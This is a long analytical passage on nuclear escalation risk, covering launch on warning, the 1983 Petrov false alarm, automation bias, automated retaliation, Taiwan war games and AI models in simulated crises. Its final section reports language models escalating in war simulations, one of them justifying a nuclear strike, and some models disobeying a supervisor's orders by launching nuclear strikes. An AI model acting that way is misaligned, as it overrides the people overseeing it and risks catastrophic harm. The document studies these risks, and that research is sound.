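The United States has had the option of firing on warning since the Cold War. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called it the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the main nuclear war plan, despite critics inside the government. Russia's 2024 doctrine also allows it.

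China is also moving toward launching on warning, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military. China traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. The Pentagon says China is now building the silos, radars and satellites for what the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike". China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a launch after a false alarm would be a first strike and would break that promise.

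Britain and France have less reason to fire early because they keep most of their warheads on submarines.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, according to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report it up the chain of command at once. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alert.

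Petrov later said in interviews that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He said he had still thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

If Petrov had followed protocol, his superiors might still have waited, because they too would have seen only five missiles and no radar confirmation. But they would have had to decide within minutes, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation would have been almost certain, which is probably too strong.

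Whether an automated filter would have made the same choice depends on its design. A rule that forwarded every high-confidence alert would have reported an attack, while one that required radar confirmation, or rejected attacks too small to make sense, would have stopped the alarm. But the stricter rule could also delay or block warning of a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the leadership, which is what a government that fears decapitation most needs to detect.

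A filter that used probabilities would need an estimate, independent of the alarm, of how likely an attack was. Suppose the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and detect 99 per cent of real attacks. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

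Petrov's point about the number of missiles then lowers the probability of an attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms show five, the probability drops from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

A filter could therefore have matched Petrov's reasoning only if its designers had thought in advance about what a real attack would look like. They would also have needed to estimate how likely an attack was that night. That is a political judgement that no data can supply, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data. Software trained on peacetime data could fail when a rival starts moving launchers and jamming radars. Developers can train it on simulated attacks, but the simulations would include sunlight reflecting off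 clouds only if somebody had foreseen the problem.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) suggests that language models could strengthen this tendency, because people credit software that writes fluently with judgement it does not have.

There is good laboratory evidence for automation bias. In research Horowitz describes, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Something similar happened in combat in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that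 their system had misidentified.

A human check gives less protection against software errors when the officer accepts the software's answer without question. Suppose the software is wrong in one case in 100, and an officer who judges independently would miss one in 100 of those errors. An error would then get past both in only one case in 10,000. If the officer accepts the software's answer without question half the time, an error gets past both in about one case in 200.

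During the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese cargo ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises what four sources told CNN. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding, so it looked like any other intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation. The sources said comparable errors had happened before.

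The incident is strong evidence that a false output can reach commanders and set forces in motion, but much weaker evidence about what happens after that. A boarding would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have needed further decisions in Washington and Beijing. Biddle (2026) treats the incident as a real doomsday scenario that the technology industry has ignored, but the headline, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes too far.

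There is even less evidence about trained nuclear warning crews, though Petrov did not accept his console's warning. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that overconfidence in AI is most common among people who know a little about it, so training should help. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a crew might report an attack even after a reliable program had correctly identified the alarm as false.

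### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that escalates because automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes.

Suppose Norland and Estmark both patrol the strait with armed drones, and each side's software responds automatically to any hostile act. Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly the software is programmed to respond. If every response is 80 per cent as strong as the one before, the exchange dies out, and all the acts together add up to five times the first. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, the acts are six times as strong as the first after ten rounds and 38 times as strong after twenty. Governments could stop a fight like this if each round took an hour, but if each took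 a second, it would be over before anyone could telephone the other capital.

No military flash war has happened, so the evidence is mostly analogy. Erskine and Miller suggest that one could begin with encounters between underwater or aerial drones, or with automatic responses to cyber attacks. Stock markets are an imperfect analogy. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at little cost, whereas missiles take time to arrive and eventually run out. In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, but rival militaries share no such brake.

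Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, notes that states hide what their military AI can do. Two such systems will therefore probably interact for the first time in a live confrontation, where nobody can predict the result. He also worries about hypersonic gliders, which can steer around radars and which he expects to cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

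Satellites would still detect the rocket that launches a glider, so leaders would mostly lose time for confirming the attack and working out its target. They might have to decide on satellite data alone, and such data produced the false alarm in 1983. Singer adds that people under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first frantic days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

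### Perimeter and automated retaliation

A flash war between drones could not trigger a nuclear launch by itself if a leader still had to give the order. The Soviet Union partly removed that requirement with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, its sensors monitored radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

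Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would launch rockets to broadcast the order to other commanders, but that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may still exist in some form.

Perimeter was supposed to make a strike on the Soviet leadership pointless, so leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire at the first alarm. It was also safer than launch on warning in one respect. Because it reacted to an explosion rather than a report of missiles, sunlight on clouds could not have set it off.

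But it could fail in ways that an ordinary command system could not. Suppose the sensors wrongly detect an explosion in one crisis in 1,000, and the link to the leadership fails in one crisis in 50. If these failures are independent, both happen in one crisis in 50,000. In a conventional war, though, enemy strikes might already have cut the link. A sensor error alone would then be enough, and the risk would rise to one in 1,000. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb in the capital could trigger the sensors and cut the link at the same time. The official in the bunker would be the last safeguard, and could not reach anyone who knew what had happened.

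Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build a dead hand of its own to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more concerned that a state could use one offensively, by invading a neighbour and announcing that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervened.

### Do automated threats work better?

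A computer does not fear retaliation, so letting it decide whether to launch might make a suicidal nuclear threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on members of the British public and MPs.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order.

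Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. In the first survey, the researchers stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that line from the later two to make the test harder. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Expected risk of an accidental launch |
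|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Strong opposition to defying the threat up from 10.9 to 20 per cent | Up 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | Up, but not statistically significant | Up |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change, at about 39 per cent | Support for defying the threat down about 9 points | No significant change |

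The results only partly agree. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs, though it did make MPs less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought voters would more easily accept their backing down. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported sending missiles or aircraft.

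The experiment also gave respondents more certainty than they would have in a real crisis. British intelligence might not be able to tell whether Russia had switched such a system on, or whether Putin had kept a way to turn it off. Because MPs saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The surveys show that automating a threat might bring some bargaining advantage. That could be enough to tempt a reckless government, but if both sides automated their threats, neither could back down in time.

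### Synthetic media in May 2025

False evidence can reach leaders through social media as well as through sensors. Nazir and Imtiaz report that after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025, fake satellite images of destroyed airfields spread on social media, along with AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. They argue that a fake can be dangerous even if nobody fully believes it, because the doubt it creates can make caution look like weakness.

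They say this disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict, but they name no official who acted on it, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire the same day. However, Singer writes that American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images and shared them.

A fake report of a nuclear alert would be most dangerous just before a false alarm. In the satellite example, when the estimated chance of an attack rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, an alarm that had been almost certainly false became as likely to be real as false. A convincing fake recording could raise a frightened government's estimate by as much without anyone tampering with its satellites.

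### Would a government let a machine decide?

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI is dangerous enough because it could reinforce leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information during a crisis and speed up escalation.

Singer argues that no government will hand over the launch decision to an AI system. Nobody has data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. Above all, he thinks political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. China's command structure reserves the launch decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for making nuclear decisions.

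Singer disagrees with Slovic and Lin less than the titles suggest. Singer also thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and haste. Slovic and Lin describe people whom AI misleads or overwhelms, and a president can be overwhelmed while keeping full authority.

People may also judge nuclear decisions badly without AI. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which those who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American military deaths rose. One mechanism it examines is psychic numbing, in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Software that presented a nuclear strike as a row of casualty estimates could worsen this numbing, although the experiments did not test leaders or AI advice.

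Singer's prediction is also less likely to hold for a government that fears decapitation. Perimeter shows that a superpower was willing to automate much of the process, though it left the last step to a person. Horowitz thinks autocrats who distrust their officers may be more willing to rely on algorithms, because soldiers can refuse an order.

### Pledges of human control

In a joint paper in 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

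Nazir and Imtiaz point out that the US-China statement covers only the final decision to launch. It does not restrict AI in the satellites, command centres and briefings that inform that decision. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would not violate the statement. Kimball adds that governments have no agreed definition of human control, no rules for applying it and no means of holding each other to account.

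Chatham House suggests extending the US-China agreement to every nuclear-armed state, or asking each to make its own declaration if a joint one is too difficult. Kimball would prefer a binding agreement and automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Another proposal, "default-to-delay", would make a warning system slow down whenever its data looked abnormal. Delay carries little risk for a state whose submarines can retaliate later, but a state that depends on exposed missiles may think waiting is too dangerous.

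Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement for accidents involving drones and other AI-enabled weapons. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop naval encounters from escalating. It set up procedures for notifying the other side and sharing information, and he credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. A new version could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. Under such an agreement, if a software fault caused a Norland drone to ram an Estmark ship, Norland would already have a channel for explaining what had happened.

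Estmark would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. An observer can't tell from a drone's movements whether software or an officer chose them, and Norland might not want to reveal how the software works to prove its case. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

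## How could a first strike over Taiwan grow into a nuclear war?

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island about 160 kilometres off its coast, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan but has not promised to fight for it. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China expects to be able to win a war over the island by the end of 2027. Its options include invasion, bombardment and blockade. A war would probably begin with conventional weapons, and both sides would have reasons to use them early.

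### The reward for hitting first

To invade or blockade Taiwan, China would need to control the surrounding air for weeks, because its ships would be easy targets for aircraft. American fighters are very hard to shoot down in flight but are fragile and can't move when they are on the ground. The political scientist Daryl Press explains in *Airpower and the Sino-American Contest for Military Primacy in Asia* (The International Security Podcast, 2025) that China has therefore invested heavily in sensors and missiles for destroying them at their bases.

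*Access Denied?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) modelled 30 days of fighting. In the model, the United States lost 300 to 400 or more aircraft, mostly on the ground, whether it used six large bases or spread its forces across 24. Better missile defences and jamming still left losses of 200 to 300. The results stayed poor when 36 assumptions were varied, but they depend most on the number and accuracy of China's missiles and on how well American defences work, which nobody can measure before a war. Anderson expects that in a real war the United States would withdraw its aircraft after a few days of severe losses.

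*The First Battle of the Next War*, a January 2023 CSIS report by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes an older war game with similar results, in which players fought an invasion 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated it, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In the basic scenarios, the United States and Japan lost an average of 449 aircraft, 90 per cent of them on the ground or on carrier decks, according to 19FortyFive. In more pessimistic scenarios they lost 646. The Washington Times (2023) reported that China attacked American bases in Japan in all but five runs.

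China would gain most by striking American bases before aircraft disperse and more ships arrive. But the attack would bring the United States into a war it might otherwise have stayed out of. Suppose Chinese leaders put their loss at 100 if they fight American forces at full strength, 60 if they fight them after a surprise attack, and zero if the United States stays out. By the F/S rule, attacking the bases makes sense only if the chance of American intervention is above 60 per cent. A firmer American promise to defend Taiwan might therefore deter an invasion, but it would also give China more reason to begin any invasion by attacking the bases.

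The United States has its own reason to act early. Its air force plans to move aircraft between bases every few hours or days so that China can't tell where they are. This works only if China can't watch the bases. Press thinks American leaders would face "tremendous pressure" in a crisis to blind Chinese sensors before any shooting began. They would also want to destroy Chinese missile launchers before the launchers could fire. If Chinese leaders expected these attacks, they would have reason to launch their missiles while they could still see their targets.

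Concrete shelters would reduce the pressure on both sides. One well-placed missile can destroy three to five aircraft in the open, Press estimates, but China might need seven or eight missiles to destroy each shelter if the United States jams their guidance. At four aircraft per missile, China could destroy 300 parked aircraft with 75 missiles. If each aircraft had its own shelter, China would need about 2,250. A shelter costs roughly as much as a missile, so China could not easily overcome the shelters by building more missiles. China has built hundreds of shelters for its own aircraft in the past decade or so, while the United States has added only a handful in the region, according to *USAF’s ‘Aircraft Shelter Gap’ with China Creates a Flaw in Deterrence* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

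### What "active defence" permits

China calls its military strategy "active defence". *China's Military Strategy* (2015), the official text published in Beijing Review, states that "We will not attack unless we are attacked". It also combines strategic defence with "operational and tactical offense", so China could fire first in a battle while still considering itself the defender in the war.

Analysts disagree about how far active defence allows China to strike first. According to the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Newest Defense White Paper Suggests Fundamental Change in Perspective*, active defence has traditionally allowed preemptive operations within a war but ruled out striking first at the strategic level. It suggests that this limit may be weakening because China's leaders now see a threat to their survival. Ramana (2025), in *Understanding China's Active Defense Strategy*, argues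 that China would have leeway to strike first in a war with India, because India would almost certainly not attack first.

Whether China would strike first over Taiwan depends largely on what it counts as an attack. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2005), a book by Chinese military scholars, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. A country that violates another's territorial integrity has fired the political shot, and the victim may then fire the tactical one by using force first. Since China considers Taiwan its territory, it could treat a declaration of independence as an attack even if nobody had used force. The doctrine therefore does little to show whether China would bomb Guam by surprise.

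China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is much stricter and allows no exceptions.

### When conventional attacks threaten nuclear forces

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, bases or command links, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warns that entanglement could turn a conventional war nuclear even if neither side intended it. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles but can also detect conventional ones heading for air bases. China would therefore have a strong incentive to attack the satellites in a conventional war, which would leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear attack.

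The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has examined the same danger in China's case, in a 2017 article and in testimony to a congressional commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge, 2021). The table combines her examples with Acton's.

| Attack | Conventional purpose | How the victim might see it |
|---|---|---|
| China disables US early-warning satellites | Protect its conventional missiles from interception | Preparation for a nuclear attack |
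| The US destroys DF-26 missile launchers | Protect Guam and aircraft carriers | Destruction of missiles that can also carry nuclear warheads |
| The US destroys naval radio transmitters | Cut off attack submarines | Cutting off submarines that carry nuclear missiles |
| The US sinks attack submarines | Protect its ships | Removing the missile submarines' escorts |
| The US destroys radars and air defences | Let its aircraft through | Opening a route to China's nuclear forces |

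Acton describes several ways such attacks could lead to nuclear use. The victim might fear losing its nuclear weapons and fire them early. It might also mistake an attack on its sensors for the start of a nuclear war, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. A third danger comes from the United States' plan to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. If the United States were losing the satellites and command links it needed for this, its leaders might escalate while they could still carry out the plan. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window. He later added that such a strike would almost certainly fail to disarm China or Russia, but that political leaders might not realise this.

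Cyber espionage creates a similar problem. A government that finds intruders in its warning network may not be able to tell whether they are collecting information or preparing to shut the network down.

Talmadge argues that China might tolerate any one of the American attacks in the table. Together, the attacks could convince China's leaders that the United States wanted to destroy their whole nuclear arsenal, especially if they had lost the sensors that would show how much of it was left. The leaders might then use a few nuclear weapons against the air bases that threatened them most, or set one off over the sea as a warning.

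How alarmed Chinese leaders should be depends on how often an ordinary war would involve the same attacks. Suppose they begin the war thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the United States wants to disarm them. They then suffer all the American attacks in the table, which a campaign to disarm them would certainly include. If they believe half of all purely conventional campaigns would also include these attacks, their estimate should rise only to about 2 per cent. If they believe only one in 20 would, it should rise to about 17 per cent. This supports one of the simplest proposals in *For Better or For Worse* (Acton, 2019), which is to teach military and political officials before a war that an enemy may attack shared systems for conventional reasons.

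Leaders can badly misjudge evidence of an adversary's intentions. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, and the fighting grew beyond what Beijing had expected. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats. They became alarmed when they learned that Moscow had discussed an attack with other countries, and on three occasions they thought one was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its small nuclear force on alert, although archives later showed that Moscow had not intended to attack.

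Dennis Blair, who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, thinks Talmadge gives too little weight to how reluctant both governments would be to use nuclear weapons. He had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero", and in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) he still calls them very small. Talmadge also considers the risk very low in absolute terms, but she thinks it is growing.

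China's arsenal has grown since 2021, which changes her argument. Losing some regional missiles should be less frightening to a country with more than 600 warheads. But China is also moving toward launching on warning of an attack, and the Pentagon thinks the missiles in China's new silos are very likely meant for this, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports. An attack on the sensors that provide this warning would therefore be more alarming.

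### From confidence to desperation

In a war over Taiwan, a government could start out confident and be cornered a few weeks later. Suppose China destroys 200 American aircraft on the first morning, and its leaders expect to take the island within days. Those losses make the United States fear losing the war, so it attacks launchers, radars and command posts on the Chinese mainland to save its remaining aircraft. By the fourth week, American submarines have sunk most of the invasion fleet, and the troops on Taiwan are running out of supplies. China's leaders now face a defeat that could end their rule, and the attacks on the mainland have destroyed part of their nuclear force.

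Faster targeting could shorten this sequence. Suppose the United States wants to destroy 200 launchers that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. If it finds and hits ten a day, the campaign takes 20 days, which gives Chinese leaders time to ask about its purpose and get an answer. If software helps it find and hit 100 a day, it destroys half of them on the first day. Chinese leaders might then have to decide what the United States wants before diplomats have exchanged a message. The Iran campaign showed that American forces can strike 1,000 targets in a day, though China's defences would slow them down.

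Better software could also help American planners avoid some nuclear targets. China's nuclear and conventional DF-21 missiles appear to belong to separate brigades, so an accurate system might learn to tell them apart. It would help much less with the DF-26, because crews can reportedly switch quickly between nuclear and conventional warheads on the same missile. An outdated record, like the one behind the Minab strike, could also list a nuclear storage site as an ordinary depot. Even if the software made no mistakes, China would have no way of knowing which targets the planners had told the software to avoid.

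### What the nuclear war games found

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added nuclear weapons to their wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, set in 2028, and ran it 15 times. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham) found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing. *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Fang, 2024) reports that nuclear weapons were used in eight runs, and that China used them first in seven of those. Three runs ended in a nuclear holocaust.

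*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025), written by one of the games' designers, describes games in which members of the American intelligence community played China. Their forces usually landed on Taiwan successfully, but by the third to fifth week they had too few supplies and no working port or airfield. The players then had to choose between a bad settlement, probable defeat and using nuclear weapons. American nuclear superiority did not affect their decisions. In two games, the United States launched large strikes on China's nuclear forces, but enough mobile missiles survived to destroy several American cities.

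The share of runs with nuclear use does not estimate the risk in a real war, because the players acted as military commanders and the designers kept politics to a minimum. A president or party leader might be more cautious than a commander, or take more risks to stay in power.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran a newer exercise, Azure Dragon, in October 2025. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports the results. Fifteen policy, political and defence specialists formed two teams, which advised the American and Chinese leaders over four turns. The scenario began in 2030, three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China had about 20,000 troops on the island and had already withdrawn its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States had less than 40 per cent of some of the munitions and fuel it needed.

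The Chinese team increased its force to 60,000 troops and broke out of its beachhead. The American team sank or disabled the Chinese fleet but could not defeat the troops ashore. On the last turn, when the American team had almost run out of precision munitions and jet fuel, it used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland. The Chinese team had never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first, because it was winning and thought delay would help it.

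The CSIS-MIT and Heritage games differ on who would win, but in both the losing side was usually the one that turned to nuclear weapons. Azure Dragon offers weak evidence against Talmadge's argument. In its scenario, American forces had already hit missiles that could carry nuclear warheads when play began, yet this did not push the Chinese players toward nuclear use. The evidence is weak because the players did not experience those attacks during the game.

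Earlier exercises suggest that attacks on mainland China could matter more. Another American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, reported on two games in which pressure to use nuclear weapons was generally low. But in one, the Chinese team used a low-yield nuclear weapon on Guam after American attacks on its mainland (CNAS, 2023).

Keay and Peters's exercise stopped right after the American strike, but they write that a large-scale nuclear exchange would have followed if the game had continued. The Chinese team said that some nuclear retaliation was guaranteed and that it would have considered nuclear strikes on air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters still conclude that a nuclear war could stay limited, and three-quarters of the survey responses agreed that careful targeting could confine it to the region.

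Heritage wants the United States to deploy more nuclear weapons in the region and to consider using them first. It supports this with simulations in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026), in which a language model, GPT-5.1, played both sides 100 times in each of several scenarios. A larger American regional arsenal raised American victories from 21 to 35 per cent of runs and cut Chinese victories from 32 to 19 per cent. When the United States used nuclear weapons early, American victories rose only to about 25 per cent, while all-out nuclear exchanges rose from 2 to about 14 per cent. The model worked from Heritage's own theory and data from its exercise, so the runs are not independent evidence that the theory is right.

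Cancian argues against a larger nuclear arsenal because he thinks it would take money from conventional weapons, make American first use more tempting and reduce the chances of arms control. In his war games, American first use never benefited the United States. A limited American response to Chinese nuclear use worked once, when eight American warheads destroyed the Chinese force on Taiwan and both sides accepted a return to the pre-war position.

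### The stability-instability paradox

If two countries can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, their leaders may assume that neither would start a nuclear war, which could make a conventional war seem safer. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this stability-instability paradox in a 1965 essay. Talmadge explains two views of what it means for Taiwan. The traditional view is that China's growing arsenal should make both sides avoid any war that might become nuclear. Pessimists fear that it will encourage China to attack, particularly if China also has the stronger conventional forces in the region.

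*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) compares two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, fear of nuclear war reliably limits the fighting, so a small attack carries little nuclear risk. In the "brinkmanship" model, every small attack carries some risk of losing control, and governments may use that risk to extract concessions. Johnson thinks AI makes the brinkmanship model more convincing, because AI leaves less time for thought and adds new kinds of error. Better technology may not help if leaders use it to take more risks. Jervis had made this point about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, by arguing that drivers with better brakes would drive faster.

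Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional wars. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. An American AI adviser recommends a show of force, and the United States sends a bomber. A Chinese system then warns of an American attack and recommends striking first. Eighty-five minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. In the second, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs the naval base that houses China's missile submarines. China takes this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii.

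The stories show how delegation, speed and entanglement could combine, but not how likely this is. In the first, leaders on both sides accept their software's advice within minutes, though they would have many chances to refuse it. The second is more plausible because it needs only one unauthorised drone attack, followed by decisions that people might well make under pressure.

### What could stop the escalation

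Fear of nuclear war has restrained countries that were already fighting. Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea, and both governments kept it secret. In 1969 China and the Soviet Union eventually negotiated after fighting on their border. When India fought Pakistani troops in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, it ordered its air force not to cross the line dividing Kashmir. These cases show that governments can accept military disadvantages to keep a war small, but none involved weeks of attacks on a nuclear power's missiles and radars.

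The United States and China could also spare certain targets. In Azure Dragon, both teams avoided cities, and on the third turn the American team discussed not attacking the Chinese mainland. If the United States spares the mainland, launchers there can keep firing at American bases. Long-range bombers and submarines could reduce this danger by letting the United States fight from farther away, though Anderson says it is unclear how effective they would be.

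Restrictions work only if both sides recognise them. In a CNAS game described by the NZ Herald, each side thought its opening strikes were limited and expected the other to see them that way. But each then treated the other's strikes as attacks on its home territory.

Offering China an acceptable way out may matter more than threatening it. In the CSIS-MIT games, diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade a losing Chinese team from using nuclear weapons. A settlement that let China's leaders claim some success would give them less to lose by backing down. But Taiwan and the United States might reject such a settlement if they were close to winning, and China might not trust them to keep to it.

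Leaders would also need to reach each other. The Department of War reports that in late 2024 the Chinese military ignored a request from America's top general for a call, and that it has often cancelled talks to show displeasure. But the two militaries held talks that year on communicating in a crisis, and the department says it wants more contact. Talmadge recommends direct links between senior officers as well as political leaders.

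Agreements made in peacetime could offer some protection. Acton suggests a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, because the most important warning and communication satellites orbit far above most others. He also proposes a norm against cyber interference with command systems, but expects both measures to be very hard to define and enforce. In the meantime, each government can act alone by putting a senior official in charge of checking its war plans for attacks that an enemy could mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

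## What do AI models choose in simulated crises?

No government says it will let a language model decide whether to start a war. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. The seven include Russia, although Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such pledge.

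A model can still influence the decision before it is made, by sorting intelligence or drafting options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American national security agencies have begun using versions of commercial models, and that developers are working on tools to help senior officials compare courses of action. For example, an officer could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. In Tangermann's *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, the nuclear security expert Tong Zhao says it is uncertain how far militaries rely on such advice in real decisions.

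Suppose a Norland officer asks a model for three responses to an Estmark blockade, and it lists a warning shot, a raid and a missile strike. Norland's president keeps full authority but may never consider a concession because the model didn't list one. Automation bias makes the officer less likely to notice that the option is missing.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play all eight countries in a fictional world. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

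All five models escalated early, and none moved significantly towards peace over the two weeks. They also built up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a raw version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the scenario without an initial conflict, it used nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of its actions, compared with about 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat.

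Playing a country called Red, GPT-3.5 chose a full nuclear attack on Purple after Purple acquired nuclear weapons. Strategists would recognise its stated reason, to "neutralize their nuclear threat", as the logic of preventive war.

Newer models have also made catastrophic choices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent such choices, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

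*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to the same simulated crisis. Players advised an American president whose carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

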